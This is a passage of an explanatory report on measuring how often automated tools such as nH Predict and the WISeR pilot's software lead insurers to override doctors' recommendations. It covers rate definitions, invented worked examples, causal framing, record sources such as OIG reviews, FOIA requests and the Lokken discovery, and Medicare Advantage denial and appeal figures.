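# Measuring how often automated decisions override expert recommendations

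## What counts as an override and how the rate is defined

In the study of automated decision-making, an override is a final decision that follows a computer system's output against the recommendation of the professional responsible for the case. For example, a doctor orders four weeks of nursing care, a program predicts that two and a half will be enough, and the insurer pays for two and a half. Or a nurse judges that a man needs forty hours of help at home each week, a scoring formula gives him thirty, and the agency provides thirty. Overrides also occur in courts, child-welfare offices and hospitals. Counting them takes care because several different fractions are called the "override rate" and many real decisions fit the definition only in part.

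Much of the recent evidence comes from health insurance in the United States. Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people and some younger people with disabilities, covers 70 million people, according to *Medicare Program Integrity*, a brief from the health-policy research organization KFF. About 55 percent of eligible people now choose Medicare Advantage, the privately run version, according to Undark's *Will AI Fix Prior Authorization — or Make It Worse?*. Medicare pays a company a set amount per member, and the company must cover whatever traditional Medicare covers. For expensive care, Medicare Advantage has nearly universal prior authorization, an insurer's requirement that a treatment be approved before the patient receives it. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* reports that in 2026, 95 percent of members are in plans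 that require it for stays in nursing facilities.

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays providers directly, has used prior authorization sparingly. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model is a pilot that expands its use. Since January 1, 2026, private companies in six states have used AI to help review requests for selected services, such as nerve-stimulator implants and spinal steroid injections. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, set out the plan in *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025). The pilot is scheduled to run for six years, and the companies earn a share of the spending they avert. Olsen reported in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (2026) that the Senate had voted along party lines in July against ending it.

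### One patient's case

*AI-Generated Denials*, a note in the *Columbia Law Review*, retells the plaintiffs' account of Carol Clemens's case in the lawsuit over UnitedHealth's nH Predict tool. According to that account, Clemens entered a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term nursing and rehabilitation, in December 2023. She had survived a life-threatening collapse and could not walk unaided or eat solid food. Her doctor prescribed a stay until at least January 18, 2024. After ten days, her insurer notified her that it would stop paying. She appealed, and a day later the insurer denied the appeal, calling a longer stay "not medically necessary". She went home on January 3, fell three days later and returned to the hospital with a severe brain bleed.

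The plaintiffs say that software, not a clinician, made the decision. A different patient's file shows more clearly what such software produces. That patient entered a nursing facility on June 3, 2019. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) describes a document from naviHealth, the contractor behind nH Predict that UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum bought in 2020. The document appears to project, based on "similar patients", that this patient would need 16.6 days of care. The patient's attorney says naviHealth refused further coverage on day 17.

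A person normally reviews the automated projection before a refusal is issued. CMS notes that federal rules require a physician or another professional with suitable expertise to review any refusal on medical grounds before a Medicare Advantage plan issues it. Under CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology*, a licensed clinician must also review every WISeR refusal. This sign-off reviewer works for the insurer or its contractor and confirms or changes the automated output before it takes effect.

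After a refusal, the patient can appeal to the insurer, then to an independent reviewer that CMS hires, and then through three more levels, the last of which is a federal judge. Few patients appeal, although insurers reversed 95 percent of the appealed refusals of nursing-facility admission, according to *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a review by the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG).

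Let E be the expert recommendation, A the automated output and D the final decision. Clemens's story gives E (a stay until at least January 18) and D (no payment after about ten days), but not A. The 2019 patient's story gives A (16.6 days) and D (refusal on day 17), but not E. Identifying an override requires all three for the same patient.

### Three rates from the same thousand requests

In the simplest coding, E, A and D each take one of two values, approve or refuse. Three rates follow:

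- disagreement rate = P(A ≠ E), the share of all cases in which the automated output differs from the expert recommendation;
- override rate = P(D = A and A ≠ E), the share of all cases in which they differ and the decision follows the output;
- conditional override rate = P(D = A given A ≠ E), the share of disagreements in which the decision follows the output.

The second is the product of the other two. Prior authorization also simplifies the coding, because a request normally reaches the insurer only after a clinician has recommended the service. E is "approve" on every row, and a disagreement is any row where the tool's output is "refuse".

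In an invented example, an insurer receives 1,000 requests, and its tool would deny 140 of them. The sign-off reviewer denies 120 of those 140, plus 10 requests that the tool would have approved.

| | Reviewer denies | Reviewer approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool would deny | 120 | 20 | 140 |
| Tool would approve | 10 | 850 | 860 |
| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

The disagreement rate is 140 out of 1,000, or 14 percent. The override rate is 120 out of 1,000, or 12 percent. The conditional override rate is 120 out of 140, or 85.7 percent. The denial rate, which insurers usually have to publish, is 130 out of 1,000, or 13 percent.

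Someone could report any of these as "the" override rate. A reporter with access to the tool's log but not to the decisions might write that the algorithm overrules doctors 14 percent of the time, though 20 of those patients got their care. An analyst with only published totals might use 13 percent, which includes ten refusals that the tool did not recommend. A patients' lawyer would probably prefer the conditional rate, which shows that when doctor and tool disagree, the decision follows the tool six times out of seven. The insurer would rather say 12 percent of all requests. A fifth possible rate measures something different, the share of denials that match the tool's output (120 of 130, or 92 percent).

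The rates can also move in opposite directions. Suppose the insurer retunes the tool so that it flags only the 60 weakest requests, and the reviewer denies 57 of them. The disagreement rate drops from 14 to 6 percent and the override rate from 12 to 5.7 percent, while the conditional rate climbs from 85.7 to 95 percent. Someone could accurately report either that overrides have halved or that reviewers now almost never depart from the tool. A useful report gives both the disagreement rate and the conditional rate, because their product is the override rate and neither can be worked out from the override rate alone.

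The 20 requests that the reviewer approved against the tool's output are professional overrides, the reverse of automated overrides. In the ten that she denied on her own, also against the tool's output, one professional overruled another.

All this assumes that the tool has an output that means "refuse". Many insurers say theirs does not. The three companies that the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined consistently stated that their automated systems could only approve care, and that physicians made any final denial on medical grounds. One UnitedHealthcare model sorted procedures into those it "auto approved" and those it "force pended", meaning set aside for staff to examine. If an analyst codes such a tool literally, A is never "refuse", so the disagreement and override rates are both zero, even though the tool selects which patients must face a skeptical reviewer.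 CVS developed a program that steered attention to requests with "a significant probability to be denied". If a system scores requests this way, it seems better to derive A from the score, state the cut-off, and report separately how many cases the system sent to a person.

### Partial and administrative refusals

Insurers often approve only some of the days, hours or sessions of care that a doctor requests. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) gives the example of a plan that approves 10 of 14 therapy sessions. In 2024, insurers denied 7.7 percent of requests in whole or in part, and 73 percent of those denials were complete. Counting only complete denials would lower the rate to about 5.6 percent. An override rate also depends on whether partial denials are counted. WISeR has intermediate outcomes as well. The version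 history of CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) lists "provisional partial affirmation" and "dismissal" among the decision types that CMS clarified in February 2026.

Once the quantities are numbers, strict equality stops being useful. A projection of 16.6 days and a refusal on day 17 match only after rounding. A doctor's estimate and a program's estimate, on the other hand, will hardly ever coincide to the day, which would push the disagreement rate towards 100 percent. The analyst has to set a tolerance in advance, for instance that a gap of two days or less counts as agreement. For the larger gaps one can measure how far the decision moved from the doctor's figure towards the tool's:

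share of the gap = (E − D) / (E − A)

If the doctor asks for 28 days, the tool projects 17 and the insurer pays for 20, the insurer has cut 8 of the 11 days in dispute, a share of about 73 percent. The share is zero if the insurer pays for the number of days the doctor requested and one if it pays for the number the tool projected. An average of these shares is more informative than a yes-or-no count, but it gives a dispute over three days the same weight as a dispute over thirty, so a report should also give the total number of days lost.

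Substitution is harder to detect because the replacement appears in the data as a separate, approved request. For example, an insurer may refuse a nursing facility and pay for nurses' visits at home instead. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations put the average cost to traditional Medicare in 2022 at about $1,907 for 30 days of home visits and $14,650 for a nursing-facility stay. It found that UnitedHealthcare's refusals of nursing facilities rose while its home-care requests more than quadrupled in a year. The subcommittee's data did not show how many home-care patients had first asked for a facility, and the company attributed the growth to unrelated business decisions. Identifying the overrides would require records that link both requests to the same patient.

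Some denials have no bearing on the doctor's judgment. Insurers can deny requests for administrative reasons, based on the terms of a member's plan, and employees without clinical training can make these decisions. If a patient's coverage lapsed last month, the insurer may be right not to pay for an operation even if the doctor is right that she needs it. If 30 of the 120 matching denials in the invented example were administrative, the analyst should remove them from both the numerator and the denominator. That leaves 90 overrides among 970 requests, or 9.3 percent, and a conditional rate of 90 out of 110, or 82 percent.

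Refusals over missing paperwork fall between the two. A reviewer who writes "not medically necessary" may mean that the treatment is wrong for the patient or that the request lacked a document, such as a scan. KFF suggests that missing paperwork may be one reason so many appeals succeed. An audit should probably put these refusals in a separate category and report the rate with and without them.

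The rate also depends on whether D is the first or last answer to a request. Under WISeR, a provider can resubmit a refused request as often as it likes and can ask to talk to a reviewer who is a fellow clinician. A request refused in March and approved in April counts as an override if D is the first answer, but not if D is the last. The first answer shows how the tool and the reviewer work together, while the last shows what care the patient eventually got. Counting each resubmission as a new request would mix the two and inflate the denominator.

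### An expert who has already seen the output

The definitions treat E as the professional's own view, which is accurate only if she formed it before she could see or guess the automated output. A doctor who would have asked for 28 days may well ask for 17 to avoid a dispute if she learns that the tool projects 17. The record then shows agreement, even though the output influenced the outcome more than it would have if she had objected and been overruled.

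There is some evidence that this can happen. A January 2022 UnitedHealthcare presentation, obtained by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a naviHealth coordinator completing nH Predict while the patient is still in the hospital. For some groups of patients, the coordinator then works with the hospital's discharge planners to "influence" where the patient goes next. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not make authorization decisions about admission to facilities, and that the document was wrong if it implied otherwise. Even if nH Predict did not make those decisions, a discharge planner who has heard the coordinator's view is no longer an independent source of E.

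In an invented example, doctors learn of the tool's output early and trim or drop 50 of the 140 requests that the tool would deny. The reviewer would have denied 45 of those 50. If all 50 stay in the data as agreements, the disagreement rate falls from 14 to 9 percent and the override rate from 12 to 7.5 percent, but the patients are no better off. If doctors never file some of the requests, those requests don't appear in the data at all. The recommendation should therefore carry a time stamp from before the professional could first see the output. Without such a time stamp, the measured override rate is best read as covering only open conflicts.

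### Whether the output caused the decision

D = A means only that the decision matched the tool's output. The reviewer may have read the chart, formed her own opinion and never looked at the tool. CVS told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that its reviewers were "not directed to review" the notes from its predictive tools, though they would have been able to see them. We can't tell from a table of E, A and D whether a reviewer ignored the notes or copied them.

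A causal definition asks what would have happened otherwise. For each case, let D(1) be the decision the reviewer reaches with the output in front of her, and D(0) the decision she would reach on the same file without it. With two-valued decisions, the output caused an override if

A ≠ E, D(1) = A and D(0) = E.

An override is causal if the doctor's and the tool's recommendations differed, the decision followed the tool's, and it would have followed the doctor's without the tool. In the invented example, if the reviewer would have denied 90 of the 120 overridden requests even without the tool, the causal override rate is 30 out of 1,000, or 3 percent. The matching rate, which counts all 120, is 12 percent. The causal rate can't be higher than the matching rate, and without further evidence it could be as low as zero.

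A tool's output can also turn denials into approvals. Suppose the reviewer approves 25 requests she would have refused on her own, because the tool cleared them. She denies 125 requests without the tool and 130 with it, so the denial rate rises by half a percentage point. But 55 patients get a different answer, since another 30 requests changed from approval to denial. Comparing denial rates before and after a tool is introduced could miss nearly all of these changes.

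"Without the tool" also needs a definition. It might mean the same reviewer with the output hidden, an older system, or a case where the insurer could not afford to examine the request and so paid. Under the last definition, a model that picks requests for review can cause refusals even if it doesn't affect how a reviewer judges them.

Nobody can observe both D(1) and D(0) for the same case, so a causal claim depends on comparing similar cases with and without the output. UnitedHealthcare seems to have made such a comparison in early 2021. According to minutes in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' files, initial tests of the sorting model produced "faster handle times" and "an increase in adverse determination rate". Clinicians still made the denials, but they denied more with the technology. This is closer to causal evidence than any count of matches, although the subcommittee's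 account of the minutes doesn't include the size of the increase or how the company chose the cases.

According to the minutes, the extra denials were due to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. In TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*, critics of WISeR argue instead that clinicians with heavy workloads defer to the AI (automation bias), so sign-off by a licensed clinician does not protect patients enough. Under both explanations, A has a causal effect on D. The override rate, causal or otherwise, does not show whether the reviewer understood the case better or merely deferred to the AI.

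### Disagreement between experts as the baseline

Doctors disagree with one another, so the tool's 140 refusals should be compared with the number a second doctor would refuse if she read the same 1,000 files without the tool. The baseline is P(E₂ ≠ E₁), where E₁ is the first doctor's recommendation and E₂ is the second's. If the second doctor would refuse 110 requests, the baseline is 11 percent, which is most of the tool's 14 percent disagreement rate. If she would refuse 20, the tool disagrees with the first doctor far more often than a colleague would. Equal totals would not show that the tool and the second doctor agree on individual cases, since they might refuse entirely different patients. Some agreement also arises by chance, and kappa is the usual correction for that.

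For a fair comparison, the second expert should work only from the file, as the tool does, even though the treating doctor has examined the patient. She should also see the same mix of cases, because two doctors will agree about nearly every routine request and disagree about borderline ones. The separate baseline for the conditional rate is how often the sign-off reviewer would have gone against the treating doctor if a human colleague, instead of the tool, had advised refusal. A reviewer who follows colleagues' advice to refuse as readily as the tool's is no more deferential to machines than to people.

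An override is therefore not in itself an error. The treating doctor can be wrong, and under traditional Medicare the doctor or the doctor's employer earns more by providing more care. The companies in WISeR earn more when they avert spending, so neither side's judgment can be used to measure the other's errors. The health department's inspector general had a sample of Medicare Advantage denials from 2019 re-examined and found that insurers should have approved 13 percent of the requests, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. That failure rate is serious, but the reviewers did not fault most of the denials under Medicare's coverage rules. An earlier pilot of prior authorization for routine ambulance trips in traditional Medicare denied some patients their rides. CMS cites an evaluation that found no harm to quality or access and no increase in emergency care, hospital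 stays or deaths. Neither finding isolates denials that followed an automated output, so both are evidence about overruling doctors in general.

Neprash and Barnett compared the six states in the WISeR pilot with the rest of the country over the pilot's first six months. According to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026), they found that encounters for spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0 percent and those for the other targeted services by 19.5 percent. Some of the decline presumably came from refused requests, and some may have come from requests that doctors never made. Neprash said the researchers cannot yet tell whether the care patients went without "was wasteful or necessary".

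## Getting the records

The expert recommendation, the automated output and the final decision for a single request are usually stored in different places. The doctor's office has the order it sent, the insurer has the decision, and a contractor that the doctor never deals with may have the output. Outsiders have obtained some of these records through government inspections, freedom-of-information requests, lawsuits, reporting laws and patients' requests for their own files. Nobody appears to have published all three items for a large set of requests.

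### The minimum record

The best source is request-level data, with one row for each request, whether approved or denied. Each row needs the following fields.

| Field | What an analyst cannot compute without it |
|---|---|
| Expert recommendation, with quantity and time stamp | The disagreement rate, the share of the gap, and whether the doctor formed her view before seeing the output |
| Automated output, cut-off and model version | All three rates, and any change after the company retunes the tool |
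| What the reviewer saw, and for how long | Whether the reviewer could have relied on the output or had time to check it |
| Final decision, with quantity and reason code | The override rate, and the split between medical and administrative refusals |
| Contractor | Separate rates for each company that reviews requests |
| Appeal and its result | The appeal rate, the overturn rate, and the last answer as opposed to the first |
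| Later outcome, such as a return to hospital | Whether patients fared worse after an override |

The analyst needs records of approvals as well as denials. In the earlier invented example, a file of denials would leave out the 20 requests that the reviewer approved against the tool's output. Without them, the analyst could not tell whether the conditional override rate was 86 percent or 30 percent.

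The model version is easy to overlook. In the invented example, pooling the requests from before and after the insurer retuned its tool gives 177 denials out of 200 flags. This is a conditional rate of 88.5 percent, which neither version of the tool had.

Screen logs can show whether a reviewer had time to read the file. In a lawsuit against the insurer Cigna, the plaintiffs allege that a system called PxDx let doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*. Nobody can read a chart at that speed. Long viewing times are harder to interpret, because a file can stay open while the reviewer is away.

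### Inspectors and Medicare's planned data collection

The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) can demand records from companies that Medicare pays. For two related reviews, the office obtained records of requests for care that 19 Medicare Advantage companies had handled in June 2024. One review covered nursing facilities, and the other, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covered long-term acute care hospitals and rehabilitation hospitals.

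This route yielded fields missing from insurers' public totals, including the type of facility, the contractor and the result of any appeal. These fields let HHS OIG calculate that naviHealth had processed half of all requests for nursing-facility admission, and compare its denials with those of other contractors. The published findings do not compare denials with any tool's output. They also cover only one month, and the nursing-facility review was published two years later. An inspector could request the tool's outputs in a later round, which may be the quickest way for anyone to get a complete record.

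Both reviews recommend that CMS regularly collect data on each request, including the type of service and the contractor. CMS did not explicitly accept or reject the recommendation. HHS OIG lists it as open and expects an update on December 7, 2026.

CMS was already preparing a data collection of this kind. The version approved in September 2025 would have required every Medicare Advantage plan to report (LeadingAge, *CMS Shifts MA Data Collection Initiative to a Voluntary Pilot*). Three months later, Mulcahy (2025) invited plans to volunteer for a pilot instead, in *Service Level Data Collection for Initial Determinations and Appeals*. The first data are due in late 2026, and all plans are to join in 2027. KFF expects that the data won't be available for several years.

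The draft's 23 fields for each coverage decision supply much of the minimum record. Insurers would report the service requested, the provider who ordered it, the dates of the request and the decision, and the main reason for any refusal. Refusals for lack of medical necessity and for procedural problems have separate codes, so an analyst could exclude the procedural ones from the count. A case number links each request to its appeal. The patient's Medicare number should let CMS connect the request to later care.

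The draft has no field for an automated output or a model version. The contractor field records only whether an outside vendor took part "in any capacity". The draft also has no quantity field, so the data will not show how much a plan cut when it approved only part of a request. Several organizations that commented on the proposal asked for a field on whether the insurer had used AI, and CMS replied that it would consider additional fields in future updates. In the same round, it accepted a suggestion to record whether the approved service differed from the requested one, which would help detect substitutions.

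One of the draft fields could serve as a rough stand-in for the missing output. If an insurer's initial review points to a refusal on medical grounds, the insurer must enter the reviewer's qualifications, even if it then approves the request. An approval with that field filled in would mark a case where the initial review pointed to refusal but someone decided otherwise. Either software or a nurse might have done that review, so an analyst would need more information before counting these cases as professional overrides.

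### Freedom-of-information requests for the WISeR records

Freedom-of-information law gives the public access to records that federal agencies hold, subject to exemptions, but not to a private insurer's own files. The WISeR pilot is a better target for a records request than Medicare Advantage because CMS hired the companies itself and receives their reports.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organization, sued in March 2026 for records about the pilot. It asked in particular for agreements with the software vendors, any audits or evaluations of the program, and any tests of the vendors' technology for accuracy, bias or invented content. EFF has since released about 1,000 pages, and CMS is still producing more.

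The released documents contain a good deal of information about the program but very little about the AI. EFF's list of the documents includes CMS's agreements with the six companies, weekly status reports, complaints from medical providers, and applications from 66 companies to take part. The list also includes a data-reporting guide that describes audits and quality measures. It does not mention any accuracy test or any file of individual requests with the software's output. EFF says little is known about how the algorithms work or what data the vendors trained them on. The applications may describe the technology, but they are sales documents and cannot show how the software performed on real patients.

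The status reports would still help an analyst avoid a serious mistake. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company that handles requests from Ohio, warned CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested, and said it would automatically approve every request until the full version was ready. An April 2026 report shows that some features were still unfinished. If Innovaccer did as it said, the disagreement rate for those early requests would be zero, because the software approved them all without assessing them. Anyone who averaged them with later requests would understate how often the finished tool disagreed with doctors. To separate the two groups, an analyst would need logs that show when each version went live.

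### Court discovery in the Lokken case

During discovery in a US lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents, including internal material that no agency has collected. The fullest example so far is *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, which patients and their families filed in Minnesota in November 2023 over nH Predict. Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

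A judge dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law displaces them. The surviving contract claims are based on UnitedHealthcare's plan documents, which promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about care. The plaintiffs say software made those decisions instead.

UnitedHealth denies this. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), nH Predict estimates how long a patient will stay, how much function the patient will regain and where similar patients went afterwards. Care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, use it to plan discharge. They can approve care, but only physicians can deny it. The company says these physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient "without relying on nH Predict".

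According to the same brief, coordinators also use the tool to help set the dates on which they review whether a stay should continue, although the company says they ultimately set the schedule using their own clinical judgment. An earlier review makes an earlier refusal possible, even if the physician never sees the projection. A record for this kind of tool should therefore include the projected discharge date and the date of each review.

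UnitedHealth asked the court to limit the first stage of discovery to whether it had used nH Predict in place of physicians for the named plaintiffs. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused, and the two sides kept arguing about scope. In January 2026 the plaintiffs filed *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), which covered ten document requests and four written questions. Elkins ruled on March 9 in *Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026).

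| Subject | Granted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Policies, training and analysis of nH Predict | Documents on nursing-facility claims | Rehabilitation and long-term hospitals, where UnitedHealth says it does not use the tool; analyses of compliance with accepted medical standards |
| Development of nH Predict | Documents on design, goals, approval and use; names of the developers | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind the tool |
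| Purchase of naviHealth | Documents on handling post-acute claims and projected savings | Companywide value, revenue and profit |
| Investigations | Government inquiries into AI in post-acute claims | Internal inquiries into other algorithms |
| Staff incentives | Evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors | Disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | Documents and membership of the company's AI Review Board | Nothing |
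| Staff who ended coverage | Names and contact details for 300 patients' cases; names of staff trainers | The same details for every patient in the proposed class |

UnitedHealth also wanted to exclude documents from before July 1, 2019, when naviHealth began using nH Predict for its plans. Elkins ordered the company to produce the policy and training documents from January 1, 2017 onward and the incentive documents from November 2017 onward. She reasoned that changes in the company's practices when it adopted the tool were directly relevant. The earlier documents also give the plaintiffs a baseline for a before-and-after comparison.

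To count overrides, an analyst needs the projection for each patient but not the source code, which was refused. UnitedHealth had already offered claims data for the proposed class, a sample of administrative records, and template nH Predict reports. If the sampled records contain each patient's projection, the facility's own plan, and the date coverage ended, an expert could calculate how often they coincided.

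The class includes only people who, the plaintiffs say, lost benefits because of nH Predict. To calculate the conditional override rate, the plaintiffs' experts would also need records of stays that the insurer kept paying for after the projected date, because those patients belong in the denominator.

The names of the coordinators and physicians in 300 cases may be especially valuable because lawyers can question them about what was on their screens, which the company's databases may not record. The order does not specify how to choose the 300 cases. With a random sample, an estimated share would have a margin of error of at most about 6 percentage points. If either side picked the cases, the results would describe only those cases.

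By February 2026 UnitedHealth had produced more than 5,500 documents, totaling nearly 55,000 pages. *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (Elkins, 2026) gave the company until May to produce parts of the rest. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) shows that in August the two sides were still fighting over the company's Medicare bids. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) sets the current timetable, which allows fact discovery until March 11, 2027, and has the case ready for trial around December 6, 2027, four years after the complaint. The court has not yet ruled on whether nH Predict made coverage decisions.

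### Reporting and logging laws

In principle, reporting laws produce records without an investigation or a lawsuit. The broadest US requirement, a 2024 federal rule called CMS-0057-F, makes Medicare Advantage companies and several other kinds of insurer publish prior-authorization figures on their websites each year, starting on March 31, 2026 with the figures for 2025. They must give the percentages of requests they approved, denied and approved after an appeal, along with average and median decision times. The figures don't cover any tool's output, and they combine all services except drugs, so nobody can separate requests for nursing facility care from requests for scans.

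Since October 2025, Maryland has required health insurers to state in their quarterly reports on denials whether they used AI, an algorithm or other software in making those decisions. A regulator can use the answers to decide which insurers to examine. The answers can't be used to calculate an override rate, because they leave out requests that the software would have refused and a person approved. An insurer that believes its tools can only approve care might also answer "no" every time. The reports also leave out Medicare Advantage plans, which have produced most of the recent evidence, because federal law displaces most state regulation of them.

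Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically. Under Articles 19 and 26, the company that supplies a system and the organization that uses it must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 86 gives a person affected by certain decisions the right to an explanation of the system's role. The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for benefits and health services, and systems used for pricing and risk assessment in health insurance. A private insurer's tool for judging claims does not obviously fit either description.

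These duties are not yet in force. The 2026 Omnibus, a law that amends the Act, postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2, 2027 for uses on that list and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The right to an explanation applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before the first of those dates either. Even then, the logs may lack what analysts need. Article 12 does not require a benefits agency to record what the caseworker recommended before seeing the output, and the agency may delete the log before an eight-month appeal ends.

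### Requests for one's own file

People can often get records about themselves that researchers cannot. Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to a copy of the data that an organization holds about them, normally within a month. If a decision is fully automated and has serious effects, they can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. In the United States, federal health-privacy rules let patients obtain the records that a health plan uses to make decisions about them, including claims and case-management files, usually within 30 days. An insurer could dispute whether these records include a tool's projection by saying that it did not use the projection to decide anything.

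The notices that patients receive automatically are less informative. UnitedHealth Group says a patient in a nursing facility gets a notice when coverage is about to end, but gets the detailed explanation only after appealing. Few patients appeal, so most never receive that explanation.

A patients' organization could pool many files. These would show what the software produces and what reviewers wrote, but they would not give a reliable override rate, because the people who volunteer are likely to be those whose care an insurer refused. The files would also help to check a larger dataset. If a volunteer's file contains a projection that is missing from the insurer's data for the same request, the insurer's data are incomplete.

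### Patient privacy and trade secrets

The most useful records are also the most private. One exhibit in the Lokken case is a two-page "Medical Director Review Form" about a patient named Frank Chester Perry. A form like this could show what a reviewer considered before deciding. In the *Joint Motion to Continue Sealing* (2026), both sides asked the court to keep the form from the public because it contains his health information. The objection is sound, and removing his name might not protect him, since a diagnosis, a facility and a date can together identify someone.

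Courts usually deal with this through protective orders, which let the parties use documents for the case and restrict disclosure to anyone else. The *[Proposed] Stipulated Protective Order* (2025) in the Cigna case covers both health information and proprietary business information. Such an order makes it easier for a company to hand over documents but does little to help outside researchers. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* notes that the Lokken discovery materials will not be publicly available. The public may see an override rate only if one enters the public record through an expert's report or a trial.

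Companies also have a reasonable interest in keeping their models secret. With enough of a tool's inputs and outputs, a competitor could build a fairly accurate copy, and doctors could learn which wording gets a request approved. In a 2025 case about the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's highest court held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

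Secure access is often better for research. The data stay on the holder's computers, where approved researchers run their analysis, and staff check the results before releasing them. CMS already offers this kind of access to Medicare claims and could do the same with the request-level data. It has told commenters that it will look for ways to make those data public while protecting patients' privacy.

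Aggregation protects privacy further, but someone has to join the records before adding them up, because separate totals for the tool's refusals and the reviewer's denials would not show how many were the same requests. The four-cell table in the invented example gives all three rates without revealing any patient's name or any code. More detailed tables are harder to publish. Medicare's rules bar researchers from publishing counts between 1 and 10, and a table by facility, model version and reviewer would have many cells that small. An insurer could publish the simple table for each version of its tool and let an outside auditor check a random sample of the underlying rows.

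## What denial and appeal counts show

Most of what the public knows about insurers overruling doctors comes from counts of denied requests, appeals and successful appeals. Senators, patients' lawyers and nursing-home groups have all used these counts to argue that algorithms wrongly deny care, and the counts support part of that argument.

### Two federal reviews of June 2024

The most detailed totals are in HHS OIG's two reviews of requests from June 2024. The 19 companies in them had 29.3 million members, or 86 percent of everyone in Medicare Advantage, according to the MedPage Today article *Private Medicare Denies Long-Term and Rehab Care at Exceedingly High Rates* (2026). The reviews covered skilled nursing facilities; rehabilitation hospitals, which provide intensive therapy after events such as a stroke or brain injury; and long-term acute care hospitals, which treat people with several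 serious conditions for more than 25 days on average. KFF compiled the main results and added what traditional Medicare paid for an average stay in 2023.

| | Skilled nursing facility | Rehabilitation hospital | Long-term acute care hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests denied | 12% | 54% | 65% |
| Denials appealed | 18% | 31% | 36% |
| Appealed denials overturned | 95% | 43% | 36% |
| Average payment per stay | $16,000 | $24,000 | $43,000 |

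Insurers denied the most expensive care most often. This could reflect a financial motive, but it would also happen if fewer patients met the coverage rules for more intensive care. LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* reports that for-profit plans denied 13 percent of nursing-facility requests, while nonprofit plans denied 8 percent. HHS OIG thought financial incentives might partly explain this difference.

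The companies' denial rates for nursing facilities ranged from 0.4 to 23 percent, but both extremes come from small insurers. Molina Healthcare, which had the highest rate, received 591 requests. The company with the lowest rate received 242, so its 0.4 percent is a single denial. The large insurers' rates were much closer together. Humana denied 13.5 percent of 26,450 requests, and UnitedHealth denied 12.9 percent of 41,486.

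For long-term acute care hospitals, the differences are too large to dismiss this way. CVS denied 80 percent of requests, Humana 72 percent and UnitedHealth 71 percent, while the other 16 companies together denied 42 percent, according to *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* (Becker's). The University of Pittsburgh Medical Center's plan denied 8 percent. For rehabilitation hospitals, UnitedHealth denied 66 percent and the 16 smaller companies denied an average of 41 percent.

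In the nursing-facility review, HHS OIG also found that naviHealth, which handled half of the requests, denied 14 percent of those it reviewed. Insurers that reviewed requests themselves denied 11 percent, and other contractors denied 9 percent. When patients appealed naviHealth's denials, the insurers overturned 97 percent.

NaviHealth therefore issued about 7,700 of the 13,500 denials that month. At the in-house rate of 11 percent, it would have issued about 1,600 fewer. Some of that gap may exist because the insurers that hire naviHealth have stricter policies or sicker members. Comparing naviHealth with in-house reviewers at the same insurer would be more convincing.

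The largest difference in the nursing-facility review was between people who already lived in a nursing home and everyone else. Insurers and their contractors denied 40 percent of requests from the first group and 11 percent from the second. Nursing-home residents may need a skilled nursing stay after a hospital visit because long-term residence does not normally include daily skilled nursing or therapy. Some insurers said these patients could return to their nursing home and receive occasional skilled visits there. Others said that patients with severe cognitive impairment might not be able to take part in therapy. Both explanations are judgments about what care a patient needs, so these denials probably include many real conflicts with the doctor who requested the stay.

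The reviews are weaker evidence of a trend. In a July letter to UnitedHealthcare, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) noted that its nursing-facility denial rate had risen from 12.6 percent in 2022 to 12.9 percent in June 2024, which they wrote would mean thousands of additional denials a year. At UnitedHealth's June volume, the increase of 0.3 percentage points comes to about 1,500 a year. The 2022 figure also covers a full year and the 2024 figure only one month, and ordinary monthly variation could be as large as the increase.

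### Bounds on the share of wrongful denials

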